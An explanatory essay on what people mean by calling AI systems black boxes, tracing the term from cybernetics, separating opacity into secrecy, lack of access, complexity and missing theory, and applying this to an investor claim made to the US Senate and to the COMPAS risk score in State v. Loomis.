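# Kinds of Opacity in Claims that AI Systems Are Black Boxes

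## What it means to call something a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see, but whose inner workings they do not know. The term comes from electrical engineering. Today people apply it most often to artificial intelligence (AI), especially neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People mean different things by it. One speaker may be complaining that a company keeps its model secret, while another means that even the company's own engineers cannot explain the model's answers. The general name for the condition is opacity, which is relative to a person and a question. A process is opaque to someone when they cannot find out what they need to know about how it gets from input to output.

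### A claim made to the US Senate

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a written statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which US senators heard from outside experts (U.S. Senate, *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*). He wrote that proponents of safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, but that the industry had now solved this problem, "ensuring the integrity of open source code models". Two months later Martin Casado, a general partner at the same firm, gave the forum nearly the same sentence in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023).

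Casado's version of the argument begins with open-source software, whose makers publish the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. Huge numbers of people check that code for flaws, so they find them sooner than they would in a closed product. Casado then turns to the objection that nobody can explain the reasoning behind a model's conclusions, and answers that recent advances have resolved it. But reading the code is different from explaining why a model gave one answer and not another, and a person can have every line of the code without being any closer to that explanation. The phrase "open source code models" obscures this difference because it makes a model sound like a kind of source code.

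Casado did not name the advances. Even if they existed, a method for explaining a model from its internals would work just as well for a company that kept the model private. Publishing the model would usefully let outsiders apply the method too, but explaining it would still be a separate task.

Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in 2023 to the US President and later to the UK Parliament. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collected the reactions in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work inside, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Carmack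 later admitted he had not proofread it and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado, when pressed, also acknowledged it was untrue. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the claim with either government. They strongly oppose the firm's position on AI risk, but the admissions they quote come from people who made or signed the claim.

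The firm's more recent language is more careful. In July 2026 it joined Meta, Microsoft and about twenty other organisations in signing NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories still compare open models with open-source software, but they do not claim that anyone has solved the black box problem. They promise that many researchers will be able to examine how the models behave, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

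### From radar sets to a theory of boxes

The historian Peter Galison, in an interview for Cabinet's *Ontology of the Enemy*, dates the term "black box" to radar work in the Second World War. Engineers at MIT's Radiation Laboratory housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. The term then passed into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

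The fullest early treatment is a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956). Ashby imagines an engineer who must deduce the contents of a sealed box. The engineer can apply any voltage or shock to the box's input terminals and observe what happens at its output terminals. The only data are a record of pairs, each giving the state of the input and the output at one moment. Everything anyone can learn about the box, given those inputs and outputs, comes from rearranging that record.

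One of Ashby's exercises shows that whether such a record can distinguish two boxes depends on the test. Two boxes look identical and have lost their labels. Each has a dial showing a number *x* and a lever set to a number *a*. At every step, box I changes its reading to *x* + 1 − *a*, while box II changes its reading to (1 + *a*)*x* − 2 + *a*. With both levers at 0, a single step tells the boxes apart, because box I's reading goes up by one and box II's goes down by two. But if both dials read 1 and both levers are kept at 1, the readings never change, so the record can't show which box is which.

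Sometimes no test of a system's inputs and outputs can determine its mechanism. Ashby describes a heavy wheel turning in liquid on the end of a spring, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With the right values, the two give identical readings for every possible sequence of inputs, so nobody could tell them apart if the middle of each were covered. Ashby also cites the mathematician Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many different networks of electrical switches can produce any given behaviour.

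Ashby's own examples of black boxes vary. Someone had to decide whether to repair or scrap a faulty bomb-sight without opening it, because it was secret and sealed. A telephone engineer was working amid live machinery that nobody wanted to dismantle without good reason. A clinician was trying to work out from a brain-damaged patient's speech which mechanisms the damage had affected. Ashby later considers an observer who could in principle receive all the information about a very large system but cannot take it in because there is too much of it. The reason the observer could not see inside did not matter for Ashby's purposes, since the same method served in every case, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to look inside.

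In a preface written for the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), Norbert Wiener called "black box" and "white box" expressions "of not very well determined usage." He defined a black box as a device that performs a definite operation on its input, though we do not necessarily know the structure that performs it. A white box is one we have built to a known plan to get a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener also described how to copy a black box by feeding the same random electrical noise into it and a set of white boxes, multiplying their outputs together, and using the averages to decide how much each white box should contribute. The combined white boxes come to behave like the black box, but Wiener noted that their internal structure may be vastly different, so even a perfect imitation of a system can leave its actual workings unknown.

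The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge generalized the idea in *A General Black Box Theory* (1963). He represented every stimulus and response as a channel connecting the box with its environment, and gave a general mathematical form for the relation between stimuli and responses. The theory covers boxes that transmit a signal perfectly, damp it or amplify it, and it applies to physical, biological and social systems. Bunge called it "superficial" because it leaves out the structure of the box and what the stimuli and responses are made of. He left these out deliberately, to show what a purely external approach can and cannot achieve. In this sense a black box is a way of describing a system. An engineer who knows an amplifier's circuit may still describe the amplifier as a black box if only its input and output signals matter for the job.

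### Choosing not to look, and not understanding

In black-box software testing, the tester works from a specification of what the program should do, supplies inputs and checks the outputs without looking at the code, which may well be available. In white-box testing, the tester reads the code and picks inputs to exercise particular parts of it. Scientists make similar choices about what to examine. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites the philosopher Helen Meskhidze's distinction between objects that really are opaque and "black boxing", in which a researcher deliberately ignores details of a model that seem irrelevant to the purpose.

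In everyday talk about AI, the term means something stronger: that nobody understands the system. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that for decades the conventional wisdom held models to be "black boxes" that no one could ever figure out. The essay is partly an account of researchers trying to prove this wrong. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues in *The Black Box Myth* that part of how these systems work is already well known. A language model responds to text by generating similar text, which explains some behaviour that people find sinister. The writer accepts, however, that the inner workings of the connected neurons are a "real black box".

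### What a neural network is

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable settings. The input, such as a sentence or a photograph, first becomes a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes the new numbers to the next layer, which repeats the process. In a language model, the last layer scores every word or piece of a word that could come next.

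A single unit, or "neuron", might have two inputs with the weights 0.5 and −0.25. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the weighted sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. A common rule keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the unit outputs 1. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the unit outputs 0. These outputs are called activations, and they are recomputed for each new input using the same weights. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B model has about eight billion weights.

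A neural network's weights are set by training rather than by hand, usually with a method called gradient descent. The network starts with more or less random weights and makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error. For each weight, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process a very large number of times.

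The arithmetic of training is easy to follow with one weight. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, and the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The error is (2*w* − 6)², and its slope with respect to *w* is 4(2*w* − 6). When *w* is 1, the prediction is 2, the error is 16 and the slope is −16. The training program moves *w* against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2 and the error is 0.64. The next step takes *w* to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03. *w* is approaching 3, which means the network has learned to triple its input. When training adjusts eight billion weights together, nobody can tell at a glance what they mean.

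People write the code that trains and runs an AI system's network, and they choose the data, the number of layers and the measure of error. A competent programmer can read that code and say what each line does. But the code for running a language model consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add, and it would be much the same whether the model had learned French or chess notation. The difference would be in the weights. The "many eyes" argument for open-source software therefore applies poorly to AI models, because a file of weights has no lines of code in which a reader could spot a mistake.

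Learned numbers can be understandable, however. Wiener describes a checkers program that adjusted its own weightings with experience and learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. Each weighting applied to a feature that a person had chosen and named, such as the number of pieces on the board or how freely they could move. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue on the If Anyone Builds It site that the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have stated the full meaning of every number inside it. In a modern network, training determines both what the units respond to and how much they count, and it doesn't label what they respond to.

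Researchers can sometimes label parts of a trained network. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration from late 2024 by Transluce, a research lab, in which a version of Llama 3.1-8B wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in the network, and had trained another AI to summarise the patterns in English. During the error, some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 if both are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. This is good evidence that those activations contributed to the error, but Yudkowsky and Soares caution that it is far from knowing everything that even one of the positions means.

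### Four reasons for opacity, and three uses of the word

The complaints that people make about AI black boxes come down to at least four causes.

- Secrecy is opacity that lasts because someone who holds the information declines to share it.
- Lack of access is opacity that lasts because the inquirer cannot observe or alter the inside of the system, whether or not anyone is hiding it.
- Complexity is opacity that lasts because there are too many interacting parts for a person or team to follow in the time available, even if each part is understood.
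- Missing theory is opacity that lasts because nobody knows what the observed parts represent or why they produce the behaviour.

A more exact version of Andreessen's sentence is that publishing a model's code and weights ends the company's secrecy about them and gives anyone with suitable computers white-box access. Testers use this term for permission to read and change the weights and activations, whereas black-box access only lets them send inputs and see outputs. Publication doesn't reduce the number of weights, and it doesn't provide an explanation of what they represent, as the plan did for Wiener's white box.

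These distinctions matter because people call AI systems black boxes when they argue about audits, accountability and safety. In an audit, someone other than a system's maker examines the system against a stated question or standard. An auditor might check, for instance, whether a lending model treats applicants with the same finances alike. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* reported broad agreement among governments, companies and experts that outside parties need to verify the safety of AI systems. That agreement does not settle how much of the system the outside party should see.

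Accountability means that a person or organisation must give reasons for a decision and accept the consequences if the reasons are bad. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that inscrutable reasoning makes it harder for the public to judge whether algorithmic decisions are fair and to hold those in power to account. Abiri finds the problem at two levels. A person refused a benefit may be unable to learn which factors decided the case, and the public may be unable to learn the general rules the system applies to all cases.

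A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from evidence to the conclusion that a system will not cause a stated kind of harm in stated conditions. People also argue that a system is dangerous, often using its opacity as a premise. Neither argument necessarily requires examining the system's internal workings. Doboszewski and Elder maintain that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method from its performance, provided that other methods independently check its results. When performance is the only evidence, the argument depends heavily on whether the tests covered the conditions that matter. Someone who had only seen Ashby's two boxes with the lever at 1 and the dials at 1 would have seen them agree every time, but would be wrong about what happens at 0.

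## Opacity and its four causes

Most philosophers who write about opacity start from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Computer simulations calculate step by step how something like a storm or a star will behave. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that they raise several, including "epistemic opacity" ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge).

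### Humphreys's definitions

A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time *t* if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at *t*. Humphreys added a stronger notion that is not relative to a time. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

A process is opaque to X if X does not know all of its relevant elements, even if X knows 999 out of a thousand. A process can be essentially opaque to X even if X could learn any single element. For example, a person with a calculator could check any one of the trillion multiplications in a weather simulation, but checking them all at one per second would take about 31,700 years.

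Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. Science had long included projects too big for one person to understand, but a group could divide the work. Before the 1940s, theorists could not automate the derivation of results from a theory in a way that put the details completely out of human reach. Humphreys's argument depends on the limits of human speed and memory, so a different kind of agent might be able to reproduce or understand the calculations.

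### The process, the agent, the time and the relevant elements

The definition has four variables, and changing any of them can change whether something is opaque.

The process is what happens when a program runs. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024) that, on this definition, only processes are opaque, not equations or algorithms in themselves. We can therefore escape opacity by switching to a different process with the same result. A computer that adds every whole number from 1 to a billion performs about a billion additions, which nobody will check. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same total, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in three operations that anyone can check. Humphreys accepted that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

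The agent can be a person or a team. The same lending program may be more opaque to a bank's customer than to the bank's engineers, and more opaque to one engineer than to another with different training. Asking how opaque the program is therefore makes sense only in relation to a particular agent.

Opacity depends partly on time. San Pedro notes that a process can be opaque to someone at one moment and fully transparent to the same person later, because people learn. Deadlines matter too. A writer on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines opacity as an inability to survey the steps in a timely way for whoever is responsible for the decision. A diagnostic program is opaque in this sense to a doctor who needs a month to trace its reasoning but has to treat the patient tonight.

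The computer's speed is less important. Humphreys mentions it as part of the problem, but Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast for anyone to follow, yet people can still understand it by examining it afterwards.

The hardest variable to specify is which elements are relevant. Humphreys said only that this depends on the kind of process, and gave the example of a mathematical proof. One reader may regard a step as part of the justification for the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to state. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, favours a version by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek that counts only the steps of a justification. Someone who asks why their credit card application failed wants reasons, and a complete list of the electrical events in the bank's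 computer would not help.

The purpose of the inquiry can even reverse the usual ranking of systems by opacity. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* criticises the common view that neural networks are opaque by nature while decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, are transparent. Some neuroscientists who study human vision find neural networks more transparent than models made of explicit rules, because the networks show how something built a little like a brain could do the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither reveals the biological mechanism.

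The definition also leaves it unclear whether knowing an element includes knowing what it means. Humphreys quotes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of computer tape with nothing labelled "turbulence" or "temperature". A person could read every entry and still miss the properties that interest them. Physicists already have the concepts they need to describe water, but Humphreys argued that some simulations require people to invent new concepts for the patterns that appear.

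According to Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys later used the name "representational opacity" for a related problem with neural networks, the difficulty of knowing how a network builds its model of the data and what that model contains. The network's representations are implicit, so a researcher has to do further work to find out what they refer to. They are also distributed, meaning that many units together represent one thing.

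### Degrees of opacity

Humphreys remarked in a footnote that one could define partial and full opacity, and left that to the reader. San Pedro takes up the idea with three comparisons. A process can be more opaque to someone before they study it than after, it can be more opaque to one person than to another at the same moment, and one process can be more opaque than another to the same person. People can keep learning about an essentially opaque process, but their own limits stop them from reaching full transparency.

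These degrees are harder to measure. Counting the unknown elements would be a poor method, because some matter much more than others. A loan applicant who knows nine of the ten factors in a credit score, but not the one that led to the rejection, still doesn't know why the application failed. A sensible comparison has to use the same question for everyone and measure how much of the answer each person can work out.

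### Is opacity just bad software engineering?

*Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (Newman 2015) argues that opacity in simulation software usually results from how people built it. Good engineers divide a large program into components with clear boundaries, so that they can test, repair and replace each one. Scientists who write simulations often don't do this, and they add kludges, clumsy fixes that make the program run but that nobody fully understands. Engineers call the later problems caused by such shortcuts technical debt, and Newman considers opacity one of them.

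Newman supports this with a study of defects in a large, long-lived software system. Defects that spanned more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to correct as those confined to a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive from one release to the next. The study is evidence that messy boundaries between components make errors harder to fix, but not that cleaning them up would make every simulation understandable.

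The main reply is that a program can have too many routes to test. Programs are full of instructions of the form "if this is true, do A, otherwise do B", and each one can double the number of routes. Symons and Alvarado, in *Can we trust Big Data?* (2016), consider a program of 1,000 lines with one such instruction in every ten lines. If these 100 instructions are independent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ routes, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tested a billion routes per second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Many scientific programs have hundreds of thousands of lines.

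Newman agrees that nobody can check every route, but says that nobody needs to if the software is well designed. If engineers split the 100 forks evenly among ten separate components, each component has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes. Testing all ten then takes 10,240 tests, which the same machine finishes in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. This reduction depends on the components really being separate. Symons and Alvarado object that interacting components create new routes that nobody has tested, even if each component is reliable alone.

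Who is right therefore depends on how cleanly people can divide a particular program. Newman has a strong case about old code that everyone works around because nobody remembers what it does. The case is weaker for climate models. The ocean and atmosphere constantly exchange heat, so the parts of a program that represent them must interact too, however tidy the code is. The case is weaker still for neural networks, because Newman's remedy relies on designers who decide what each part does.

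Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has nothing to do with the inquirer's limits, so more skill or better practice would not remove it. Alvarado calls such cases "agent-neutral" and "agent-independent".

This is compatible with treating opacity as a relation between a process and a knower. The height of a wall is a fact about the wall, and a very high wall blocks everyone's view, but whether a wall is too high to see over still depends on the viewer's height. Similarly, the number of routes through a program doesn't depend on who tests it, but whether there are too many to test depends on the tester's speed and deadline. Alvarado's argument is a good reason to look for the causes of opacity in the system as well as in the person. It is a much weaker reason to think that a process could be opaque without being opaque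 to anyone.

### Two ways to use the word

Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, compares the problem to medical diagnosis. The symptoms are the things researchers say they struggle to do with machine learning models, such as accurately predicting their outputs. Beisbart concludes that opacity in Humphreys's sense is only part of the disease that causes them. Another cause is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models, which is also the problem with Weinberg's computer tape.

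Beisbart concludes that the word "opacity" can be made clear either by using it as an umbrella term for all these difficulties or by reserving it for a single problem that does the most to explain them. People who choose the second option often mean the problem that remains once an inquirer has the information, can inspect the system and has enough time to follow it. Creel comes close to this by setting aside concealment and lack of expertise and considering only the opacity that troubles skilled makers and users of computer systems.

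The two usages can lead people who agree on every fact to disagree about how opaque a model is. When a company publishes its model's weights, for example, one person may call the model less opaque and another may call it exactly as opaque as before. The broader usage is better for comparing causes, so from here on "opacity" means the condition, and secrecy, lack of access, complexity and missing theory are its causes. "Missing theory" means what the narrower usage calls opacity.

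### Four diagnostic questions

To find the cause of opacity in a particular case, one can settle who wants to know what, and then ask four questions.

1. Does someone hold the answer and refuse to give it?
2. Can the inside of the system be observed and altered?
3. Could a team follow the process in the time available?
4. Having followed it, would they know what it meant?

A yes to question 1 indicates secrecy. A no indicates lack of access for question 2, complexity for question 3, and missing theory for question 4. All four questions are worth asking even after finding one cause, because a system can have several, and removing one may do little about the rest.

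The first question is whether anyone knows why the model replies as it does, since a company can only keep secret what it knows. A company that withholds a model's weights may be unable to explain the model's replies itself.

The second question covers altering as well as observing because observing a part does not show whether it contributes to the result. In Transluce's demonstration with Llama, the strong date activations suggested that they influenced the answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing them, and the answer changed.

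Complexity and missing theory are easy to confuse, since both can leave a team with a mass of numbers and no answer. One test is whether unlimited time and patience would help. They would be enough if the problem were complexity, but a team that lacked a theory could trace every step and still not be able to say what the steps represented. The two problems often occur together, and a good theory can also shorten the work, as the formula for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n does.

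Each cause can occur without the others:

- Secrecy: a company refuses to publish a risk score that adds up five familiar facts about a person. (COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, is the best-known example of a secret score.)
- Lack of access: a neurologist wants to know whether one particular cell in a living patient's brain fired at a certain moment, but cannot safely put an electrode there.
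- Complexity: a government publishes ten million rules for awarding benefits, each in plain language, and nobody can work out in time how they combine in one case.
- Missing theory: researchers have a tiny network with every weight in view and can do all its arithmetic by hand, but do not yet know why the arithmetic gives the right answers. (For a time this was roughly the position with a small network trained to add numbers as on a clock face, which researchers later explained.)

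The brain example works only because the question is narrow. If the neurologist asked why the patient fell in love, an electrode would not be enough, because complexity and the lack of a theory would also be obstacles.

### Other ways to divide opacity

Several writers have listed kinds of opacity. Some sort them by cause, while others sort them by who lacks knowledge or by what they do not know, so the lists overlap but do not match exactly.

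The most influential list, from Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning, has three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from how algorithms operate at scale. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, complains that Burrell never defines opacity itself, and calls the opacity of scale a variant of Humphreys's idea. Burrell traces the opacity of scale to a mismatch between how machine learning optimises over very many dimensions at once and how people reason and interpret meanings. This kind combines complexity with missing theory, because the number of dimensions is a matter of size, whereas what a system has learned could be hard to interpret even if the system were small.

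Burrell's list includes technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code, but this is a fact about the person rather than the program. A well-written ten-line program is opaque to someone who cannot program until they take a course or ask a friend who can. The program hasn't changed, and nobody has released or discovered anything. Complexity also depends on human limits, but a system can be too complex for even a whole team with the right skills to understand. The four questions are therefore meant for an inquirer who has the relevant expertise or can call on someone who does. Other inquirers need teaching or an interpreter. This can be a serious practical problem. If a court gives a defendant a program's source code, the code is no longer secret from the defendant, who may still learn nothing from it.

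Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including which hardware and data were used. A person can have one without the others. Someone may know that a program sorts names alphabetically without knowing how its code does so, or understand the code perfectly without knowing that a faulty chip spoiled last night's run.

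These levels make a vague complaint more precise. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second, and one group has considered using neural networks to choose them. Creel reports that some physicists called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to be able to check and understand the procedure that discards nearly all their data. They were asking mainly for functional transparency. But knowing which level of transparency is missing does not explain why it is missing. A person may not know the algorithm because the code contains too many kludges or because an automatic process generated it, and these problems call for different work.

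Facchini and Termine distinguish access, link and semantic opacity. Their "access opacity" is much broader than lack of access, covering any limit on a person's grasp of how a system is built and works, whether because of the designers' policy, the person's background knowledge or the system's complexity. Semantic opacity concerns the meaning of what a system has learned, and is close to missing theory. Link opacity arises when scientists use an AI system to study something in the world but cannot learn enough from it about the causes, mechanisms or laws involved. The biologist with the decision tree has this problem, because they could understand every branch of the tree and still lack a theory of how the mutations cause the disease.

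Facchini and Termine apply their scheme separately to the training data, the training procedure and the finished model. Their account of training data illustrates all four causes. Designers may withhold the data (secrecy), or there may be too much of it to check (complexity). If the system learned in an open environment such as the web, it may be practically impossible to find out afterwards which data influenced it (lack of access to the past). Engineers may also have converted the data into a numerical form that people can't make sense of. This looks like missing theory, although Facchini and Termine add that the conversion is often irreversible, so access is part of the problem too.

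The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how a neural network produces its results from what it has learned that makes those results accurate. Ratti describes a kind of error that shows why the second matters, in which a network successfully sorts medical scans into cancer and non-cancer by relying on non-medical information in the images. A person could follow the calculation without realising this. The two parts of Boge's distinction correspond fairly well to complexity and missing theory, but the distinction leaves out secrecy and access.

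Müller classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. In shallow opacity, the people affected by a decision do not know how the system reached it, but the institution could find out. In standard opacity, the experts do not know either. In deep opacity, nobody could know what future analysis might extract from a body of data. For example, a rare nationality on a seemingly harmless list can identify someone once an analyst combines the list with other records. Deep opacity explains why nobody can promise permanent anonymity, but it concerns what people might do with the data later rather than how a given process gets from input to output.

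| Author | Category | Nearest cause | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Deliberate secrecy | Secrecy | Close match |
| Burrell | Technical illiteracy | None | A fact about the knower |
| Burrell | Scale | Complexity and missing theory | Combines two causes |
| Creel | Functional | Complexity or missing theory | Names what is unknown, not why |
| Creel | Structural | Usually complexity | Names what is unknown, not why |
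| Creel | Run | Lack of access, if no record of the run exists | Names what is unknown, not why |
| Facchini and Termine | Access | Secrecy or complexity | Also includes illiteracy |
| Facchini and Termine | Link | Missing theory | The theory is of the world, not the system |
| Facchini and Termine | Semantic | Missing theory | Close match |
| Boge | How | Complexity | Experts may also lack a theory of training |
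| Boge | What | Missing theory | Close match |
| Müller | Shallow | Secrecy | Depends on who is in the dark |
| Müller | Standard | Complexity and missing theory | Combines two causes |
| Müller | Deep | None | Concerns future uses of data |

None of these lists has a separate category for being unable to observe or alter a system's internals. The lists are about software, and a program's owner can usually pause it, copy it and read any number in its memory. A neurologist cannot do any of this with a patient's brain, and neither can a customer who reaches a chatbot only through a website.

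## Opacity caused by secrecy

Secrecy ends when whoever holds the information releases it, either voluntarily or under a court order. Secrecy is the whole problem if an inquirer would have their answer once the company disclosed everything it knew about a decision. A court order can't help if the company never knew the answer or has already destroyed the only record of it.

*What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about Burrell's list, suggests that deliberate concealment should be the easiest kind of opacity to address, because people can undo what they have chosen to do. The post adds that in practice this would mean dismantling secrecy laws that powerful interests want to keep.

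### The COMPAS score in State v. Loomis

The best-known court case about a secret score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant), rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment as one reason for refusing probation and imposed sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

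Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that judges should never consider the score at sentencing. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he said he couldn't check the score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe weighed the factors. He also objected that the score described groups rather than individuals and that it took gender into account.

Loomis could check some of what went into his score. The report listed 21 questions and answers, mostly about his criminal record, such as his number of prior arrests (12). But Northpointe treated the method for turning the answers into a score as a trade secret. Even the role of gender was in dispute, though Northpointe could presumably have settled this with a brief explanation. Loomis believed that the formula counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each defendant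 with others of the same sex.

The court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could verify the answers and argue against the resulting score, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same report as he had. This is a weak reply to the complaint about accuracy. Correct answers can still produce a wrong score if the formula is bad or someone has miscalculated. Seeing the same report as the judge did not help Loomis check the formula, which neither of them knew.

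The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. The court required every report containing a score to warn that Northpointe had withheld how it weighs the factors, and that nobody had yet tested the score's accuracy on a Wisconsin population. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

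Judges who are warned that they are missing information still have to decide without it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) give an example in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. A judge may learn that a defendant has joined a new drug treatment programme, which the score ignores. Without knowing how many points the defendant received for age or past crimes, the judge can't easily tell how far to adjust the score.

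Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, which might not have revealed the formula, but the court refused it without comment. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake.

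Northpointe later said that every agency using its tools already had full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues point out that "agency" does not include the person being scored. A corrections department could therefore have access to a formula that was kept secret from a defendant.

### A secret that did not need to be complicated

The computer scientists Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted better than people with no training. They used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which included each person's COMPAS score and any arrests in the following two years. They chose 1,000 of these defendants at random and wrote a short description of each, giving seven facts such as age, sex and criminal record. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to predict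 from the descriptions whether 50 of the defendants would reoffend within two years, so each defendant received 20 predictions.

Dressel and Farid also built models using logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. One model used the same seven facts as the volunteers. Another used only age and the number of previous convictions.

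| Method | Information used | Defendants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Northpointe's secret formula | 1,000 | 65.2% |
| Volunteers, on average | Seven facts | 1,000 | 62% |
| Volunteers, answers pooled | Seven facts | 1,000 | 67% |
| COMPAS | Northpointe's secret formula | 7,214 | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | Seven facts | 7,214 | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | Age and previous convictions | 7,214 | Almost the same as COMPAS |

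Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) gives the pooled result, and Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) gives the figures for the statistical models.

The result for the volunteers holds only under some conditions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later replication, found nearly the same result with a similar design, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. This doesn't affect the comparison between COMPAS and the two-fact model, which matters more here because it shows that a formula anyone could read would have predicted about as well as COMPAS.

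COMPAS's maker, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested the two-fact model on the same data. Testing a model this way can make it look better than it is, because it may have learned quirks of those records. The objection is reasonable in general, but a model that uses only two facts has little room to learn the quirks of thousands of records. Abrahamson cited a separate 2014 study in which a model using gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests did as well as COMPAS.

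The company also said Dressel and Farid were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs. It said most of the 137 items concerned a defendant's needs, such as housing or treatment, and the risk score had "six inputs only". This supports the case for disclosure, because a formula with six inputs sounds simple enough for a defendant's lawyer to check.

Equal accuracy alone would not show that COMPAS was simple, because a complicated formula can be no more accurate than a simple one. Two formulas that are each wrong about 35% of defendants could disagree about as many as 70% of them, if they never made the same mistake. The company's own description is better evidence of how COMPAS worked. Together with the accuracy figures, it suggests that the score was secret but not complex, and that courts did not need a complex one.

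Secrecy also made mistakes about COMPAS harder to find. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave an equation for the violence score in which each extra year of age lowered the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, checked this by plotting scores from Broward County against age. The lowest scores at each age should belong to people with no earlier criminal record, and if the equation were right, they would fall on a straight line, but they fell on a curve. On the general recidivism scale, each extra year seemed to lower the underlying score by 0.056 before about age 33 and by 0.021 after 50.

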